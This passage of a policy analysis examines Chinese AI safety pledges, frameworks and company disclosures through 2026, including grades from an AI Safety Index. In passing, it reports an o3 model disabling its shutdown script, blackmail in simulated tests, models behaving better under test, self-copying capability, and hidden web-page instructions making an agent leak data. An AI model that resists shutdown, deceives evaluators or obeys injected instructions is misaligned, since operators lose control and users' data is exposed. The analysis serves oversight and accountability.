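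The emphasis on superhuman intelligence and self-awareness may also mislead companies about when they need to act. An agent that can edit files and run programs could disable its own shutdown script without having either, as o3 did while working on simple maths. The damage would depend largely on what the operator has allowed the agent to access.

### Three other Chinese texts

The national *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, describes loss of control more vividly than CAICT does. Version 1.0 (2024) warned that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. It asked developers to keep sensitive data about weapons out of training, but its nearest remedy for loss of control was a general call for emergency controls in key sectors. The passages of version 2.0 (September 2025) quoted in CISS's glossary add regular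 tests by developers.

Those passages do not set a threshold for stopping. Version 1.0 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities "have reached a certain threshold" and requiring that they be protected throughout their life cycle. It did not give a number for the threshold or require a pause in development when a system crossed it.

CCID, another institute under the industry ministry, treats loss of control as a question of ethics. Its *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (Research on AI Ethics Risks and Governance), a slide deck from April 2025, puts it last of five risks, after infringement of rights, discrimination, harm to society and unclear responsibility. This risk covers AI whose behaviour goes beyond what humans intended, understand or can control.

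CCID warns that people may hand over so much of their thinking to AI that they become less able to act for themselves, a slower danger that CAICT's experiments don't capture. It blames blind faith in algorithms and superficial ethics reviews as well as self-learning systems. CCID sets no thresholds for this or any other risk. It recommends a general AI law with "red line" rules but does not say what they should forbid.

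Only the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, sets thresholds, in the form of red lines and early-warning indicators. The two organisations also used it to assess Chinese and foreign models, and AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory ran evaluations with software from Britain's AI institute. This shows that a Chinese laboratory could combine thresholds with tests, though it can't require other developers to adopt either.

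CAICT mentions the British software, in its survey of foreign policy, but not the Shanghai framework. The laboratory behind the framework is CAICT's partner in CnAISDA, so CAICT almost certainly knew of the framework. Using it to illustrate frontier criteria would have avoided the confusion over OpenAI's versions and given Chinese companies an example in their own language. CAICT may have preferred OpenAI because OpenAI is a commercial developer, like the companies CAICT was addressing.

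### Should present harms come first?

There are good reasons for CAICT's order of priorities. The harms it emphasises are already the subject of complaints and lawsuits. CAICT cites parents who sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, and job applicants who accuse the software company Workday of using AI that discriminated against older people. A hospital or bank can act on such problems this year, and can usually measure whether it has succeeded.

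Frontier risk is much harder to measure, because nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster from how often models resort to blackmail in a simulated office. Anthropic itself wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for such failures to pose catastrophic risks. Most of CAICT's readers will also never train a frontier model.

Work on present harms can also help with later ones. The mine's separate safety rules could stop a bad instruction whether the model made a mistake or was pursuing a goal of its own. Strict permissions and a pause before important actions would also limit an agent in either case. If companies install these controls now to deal with present harms, they will have something to build on when models become more capable.

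However, this overlap is only partial. Watermarks and hallucination tests do almost nothing to keep an agent under control. Permissions designed to limit accidental errors may also fail against a system that looks for ways around them, and a company would discover this only by testing for it.

CAICT also admits that it based its analysis on existing technology and already known risks. As with its earlier lists, this approach may leave too little time to prepare for irreversible failures, particularly if models behave better in tests than elsewhere. In the same May update, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits could not yet rule out that Claude would decide to take catastrophic action on its own.

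Time may also be short. The update's page links to another Anthropic study, whose experiments suggest that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto devices such as Android TVs. Copying is only one part of escaping control, but it is one of the abilities that TC260 treated as a future capability in 2024.

Companies already have a commercial reason to reduce hallucinations, because customers notice them and may leave. Guidance from CAICT could make more difference on frontier risk, where market pressure is weaker.

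The dispute is partly about whether one list of priorities should serve every company. CAICT's ranking seems right for a mine operator or a hospital. But the few developers whose models can act for long periods with little supervision should already test for loss of control before release, and CAICT's own examples support this. CAICT could have kept its framework and added a short set of duties for those developers, starting with a published threshold for resistance to shutdown.

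## What signatories had done by December 2026

The AI Safety Commitments had 22 signatories at CAICT's latest known count, in January 2026, the same number as in the previous summer. There is no sign that companies made a second round of disclosures after July 2025. CAICT and AIIA spent much of 2026 on new pledges about AI agents. Individual companies made the more important changes that autumn, when Tencent published outside tests of a model for frontier risks and DeepSeek had outsiders assess whether one of its models could escape human control. But there is no evidence that any signatory has published thresholds at which it would stop developing or releasing a model.

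### New pledges, mostly about agents

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments that AIIA had organised, according to AI Safety in China. Agents soon became a national concern because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China. On 5 February, the industry ministry warned about some versions of OpenClaw through its vulnerability database. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. AIIA began testing the security of cloud platforms that host the agent, and CAICT researchers worked with two universities to disclose and patch a vulnerability.

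CAICT addressed agents again on 4 November, when it led 20 founding organisations in launching a Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the founders and summarises eight measures. Four concern trust in agents, security, internal governance and users' rights. The other four are about building a market for agents, and would link agents through shared infrastructure, make them compatible, speed up their use in industry and widen access to them.

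The founders accept oversight by industry associations and the public. This is slightly more definite than the 2024 pledges, which mentioned "all stakeholders", because an association could at least ask questions and name a company that refused to answer. However, ChinaTechNews's summary mentions no inspections or penalties. It also doesn't mention weapons or agents that resist control, so on this evidence the convention isn't on the four-step scale. The convention could have given the 2024 phrase "uncontrollable elements" a meaning, for example by requiring that an agent always stop when its operator tells it to.

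| Date | Text | Organiser | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Agent safety commitments | AIIA | 13 companies |
| July 2026 | Pact on agents and personal information | China Internet Association | Baidu and others |
| November 2026 | Convention on agent development | CAICT | 20 organisations |

The July pact, reported in TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026), came from a different industry body and covers a narrower subject. With so many overlapping promises, a company can easily sign a new one without showing what it did to fulfil the previous one.

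The World AI Conference of July 2026 does not seem to have produced a successor to the Commitments Framework, which CAICT had launched there a year earlier. The main government text was an action plan for international cooperation in eight areas. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) mentions data, computing power and open-source development. One area is safety governance, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese research centre for industrial cybersecurity. Neither account mentions new duties for companies.

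### Outside assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the best-known international review of the evidence on AI risk, with more than 100 expert contributors led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It mentions the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies alongside TC260's governance framework, according to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026). This mention shows that the pledges are known abroad, but the report does not grade companies, so it is not evidence that the companies kept their promises. Its contributors include Scott Singer and Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng, so it is not fully independent of the two main English-language sources on the pledges.

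The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, assessed nine developers in the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. Three of the nine companies had signed AIIA's pledges: Zhipu (listed as Z.ai), Alibaba (through its cloud business) and DeepSeek. The table compares them with the companies that came first and last.

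| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |
| **Overall** | **D-** | **D-** | **F** | **C+** | **F** |

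The three Chinese companies did best on current harms, an area that includes safety benchmarks, watermarks and privacy, which CAICT and Chinese regulators also focus on most. All three got an F in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. AIIA's red-teaming pledge doesn't specify which dangers to test for, so a company could keep it and still fail in this area.

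The reviewers credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers and having some useful incident-response arrangements. They credited Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave. But they found no published safety framework at any of the three companies, and concluded that the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. They called leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

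Since the winter 2025 edition, Zhipu's overall grade had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F. The institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and reviewers may expect more as models become more capable, so the lower grades don't necessarily mean that either company had become more careless.

The grades have other limitations. Zhipu answered the institute's survey but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so the reviewers may have missed some of those two companies' private work. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which measures its political position more than its safety practices. The lack of a published framework is much stronger evidence than the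 difference between a D- and an F.

Concordia AI, which tests the models themselves, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. A company's promise to prevent misuse would therefore address the problem on which developers were already making progress.

### What companies had published

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Seven of the nine had signed AIIA's pledges, directly or through a subsidiary. The other two were Moonshot and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main results, which come from a Reuters report:

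- 31 releases had a published safety result for that specific model.
- Nine of those 31 had the result at or before launch.
- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.

Safety results published months after a release can't help anyone decide whether to use a new model. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released R1 as an open-source model that anyone could download, but it did not publish its safety results in *Nature* until September.

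The 3.6 percent figure is still a harsh measure of the pledges. It counts models released up to almost four years before AIIA launched the pledges. The 857 releases from nine companies must also include many minor versions that few developers would test separately, and companies may have tested models privately. A fairer measure would count only major models from 2025 onwards and compare signatories with Moonshot and StepFun. Even so, 813 releases without any disclosure suggest that the disclosure pledge had little effect.

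Several companies did more in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column, describes these steps:

| Company | Signed AIIA's pledges | Step in 2026 | Published frontier framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Yes | An 81-page system card for Hy4, with outside tests of frontier risks | No evidence of one |
| DeepSeek | Yes | An outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | None by June |
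| Zhipu | Yes | Security reviews before it released GLM-5.3's weights in stages | None by June |
| Alibaba | Yes | New guardrails for its latest flagship model, with a more powerful version kept closed | None by June |
| Moonshot | No | Weaker cyber abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro | No evidence of one |

Tencent's system card is the strongest of these actions. Thorbecke reports that no major Chinese AI company had previously published independent tests of frontier risks alongside a model. The card's test results give outsiders something to check, which the July 2025 disclosures did not. The card puts Tencent on the third step of the scale, "matched", for the risks tested. To reach the fourth, Tencent would have to specify in advance a test result that would stop a release.

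DeepSeek's assessment is the most relevant to loss of control. Its value depends on what the assessors could do with the model, whether they were free to publish, and what DeepSeek would have done after a bad result. Thorbecke does not report the findings, but DeepSeek had received an F only months earlier, so the assessment at least suggests that the grade may already be out of date.

Zhipu's staged release is an example of the "appropriate" open-source measures that the 2024 pledges left undefined. If a company first offers a model only through its own service, it can watch for misuse and fix problems before it publishes the weights, which it cannot recall. A staged release is less useful if the company has already decided to publish the weights regardless of what it finds.

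Less is known about the other signatories. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. CAICT wrote in January that AI safety in a large company usually belongs to one business unit, and that a small department struggles to influence the whole group. ByteDance's new department could help with this problem. Many of the remaining signatories, such as phone makers and security companies, may not build models for which a frontier framework would make sense.

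### The Seoul Commitments

AI Frontiers stated in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, and this was still true of Zhipu in June 2026. Sixteen months after the deadline for publishing a safety framework, the Future of Life Institute found none from the company. Zhipu's reviews before releasing GLM-5.3 are relevant to its promise to assess risks, but they don't replace the thresholds.

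The evidence is weaker for MiniMax and 01.AI because the institute did not grade either company, and the reported SemiAnalysis figures cover MiniMax only as part of a group. The statement probably still holds for all three companies, but only Zhipu's case is well documented.

CAICT does not point out this gap. Its January 2026 report says that 20 developers had signed the Seoul text and promised to complete specified tests before release. It omits the thresholds and the promise to stop, both of which CAICT had described correctly in December 2024. A reader of the newer summary could think that Zhipu had kept its promise simply by testing its models.

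People often reply that companies outside China also keep voluntary pledges unevenly, and the same assessments support this. AI Frontiers called global compliance with the Seoul Commitments "patchy". According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Their higher grades show that they publish and test more, but don't show that they would pause if they approached a red line.

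The American companies' retreat is a good reason not to treat broken promises as a peculiarly Chinese problem. But there is an important difference between weakening a published threshold and never publishing one. Outsiders noticed the retreat because they could compare the old policies with the new ones. If Zhipu had privately set a threshold and then relaxed it, nobody outside the company would know. Alibaba and DeepSeek signed only AIIA's text, so they had made no promise about thresholds.

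### Pledges, law and the market

The signatories would probably have done much of this work without the pledges. The filing rules already required them to test public chatbots for illegal content. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued ethics review measures that require companies to set up AI ethics committees, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An ethics committee differs from the safety team in the first pledge, but one group could easily serve as both. A company that points to its committee may only be showing that it obeys the law.

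Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which drew on conversations at the Shanghai conference, similarly found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Several people also argued that American limits on computing power leave the labs with less for testing. That is plausible for large experiments, such as trying to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, but it is a poor excuse for not publishing a threshold or the name of the person in charge of safety, since doing so takes almost no computing power.

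No law is known to have required Tencent's outside tests or DeepSeek's assessment, so the pledges, particularly the one on frontier safety research, are more likely to have influenced these steps. But both came almost two years after the companies signed, and pressure on them had grown in the meantime. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates about existential risk abroad and, increasingly, to pressure at home, and does not mention AIIA's pledges.

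Moonshot had not signed the pledges but limited its model's cyber abilities at about the same time. If signing had been the main cause, a company that hadn't signed should have been less likely to act. One company proves little, but its behaviour is better explained by shared pressures than by the pledges.

Commercial motives are also hard to rule out. Alibaba may have kept its more powerful model closed because it was dangerous, because customers will pay for access, or both. Alibaba could show that safety mattered by publishing the test result that led to the decision.

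The pledges may still have helped safety managers. A manager who wants money for outside tests can remind the directors that the company signed a pledge, and AIIA gives managers a place to compare methods. Neither effect would appear in the published record, so the pledges' influence is unproven, and it is probably small on frontier risk.

### What could make the pledges bind

CAICT has twice proposed checking what companies do. When it launched the Commitments Framework in July 2025, it said it would work with signatories on disclosure and "test verification", according to the article on Secrss. By January 2026, CAICT had turned this plan into a suggestion to the industry in general. There is no sign that such checks had begun by December 2026.

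A check could be simple. If a company reports that its model refuses 98 percent of requests for malicious code, CAICT could write new requests, run them on the released model and publish both figures. It could also ask the safety team for records of a release it delayed. But CAICT would have to name the company, which it rarely does in its benchmark results.

CAICT has at least listed the dangers that such checks should cover. According to AI Safety in China, when CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026, it said the frontier dimension includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new framework. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on another state-led benchmark, whose stated concerns include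 data leaks and hallucinations.

Even a good test would not give CAICT the power to stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the bodies that know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the skills to evaluate frontier models. CAICT fits the first description well, and the Cyberspace Administration fits the second.

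Standards could bring the two closer together. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with CAICT's Wei Kai as a vice-chair. According to AI Safety in China, the chair called for anticipating frontier risks at the group's first meeting. CAICT was not among the drafters of the national filing standard, so Wei's role gives it a more direct route into the rules that regulators use. The priorities that TC260 published in April include agents and safety guardrails, but not thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

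In July, the Standardization Administration went further by approving work on a mandatory standard for the security of agent applications. The same industry bulletin calls the standard the first of its kind in the world. A requirement that agents obey a stop command would bind companies more firmly than anything in the 2024 pledges or the November convention, but addressing loss of control will remain voluntary if the final text covers only passwords and data leaks.

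The National Development and Reform Commission said on 31 July that it would speed up work on a national AI law, which could cover more than agents. AI Safety in China describes a proposal from scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would have developers monitor and assess their models to prevent catastrophes, including those caused by loss of control. The proposal has no official force, but it shows how a legislator could turn the vague first pledge into a duty.

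Enforcement would be the next difficulty. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, *State of AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, called Chinese enforcement "selective and uneven" and said regulators work through campaigns. CAICT's list of government measures in 2025 includes two such campaigns, one against the abuse of AI and one against problems with platforms' algorithms. A campaign can remove thousands of fake videos after people complain, but it is much less suited to frontier risk, because the regulator has to examine a model before anything has gone wrong.

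The authorities' priorities may be changing. In July 2026, the Asia Society still found regulators focused mainly on content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. By September, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. TC260 published version 3.0 of its governance framework the same month. Thorbecke writes that it "explicitly adds" loss of control, although the two earlier versions already warned of AI escaping human control. These statements make binding rules more likely, but they don't yet require companies to meet a threshold.

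Until the law changes, reputation is the most practical source of pressure. Tencent's system card appeared within weeks of the SemiAnalysis figures and a few months after the summer grades. This timing doesn't prove that bad publicity prompted it, since an 81-page document with outside tests takes time to prepare. But a company that wants foreign customers has an obvious reason not to be the only one without a safety report.

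AIIA could apply the same pressure with little effort by publishing a table of the 22 signatories and the six pledges, with links to any evidence each company had disclosed for each pledge. Empty cells would show where a company had disclosed nothing. AIIA would need no legal power to publish the table, but doing so would be difficult because the companies with the most empty cells are its members.
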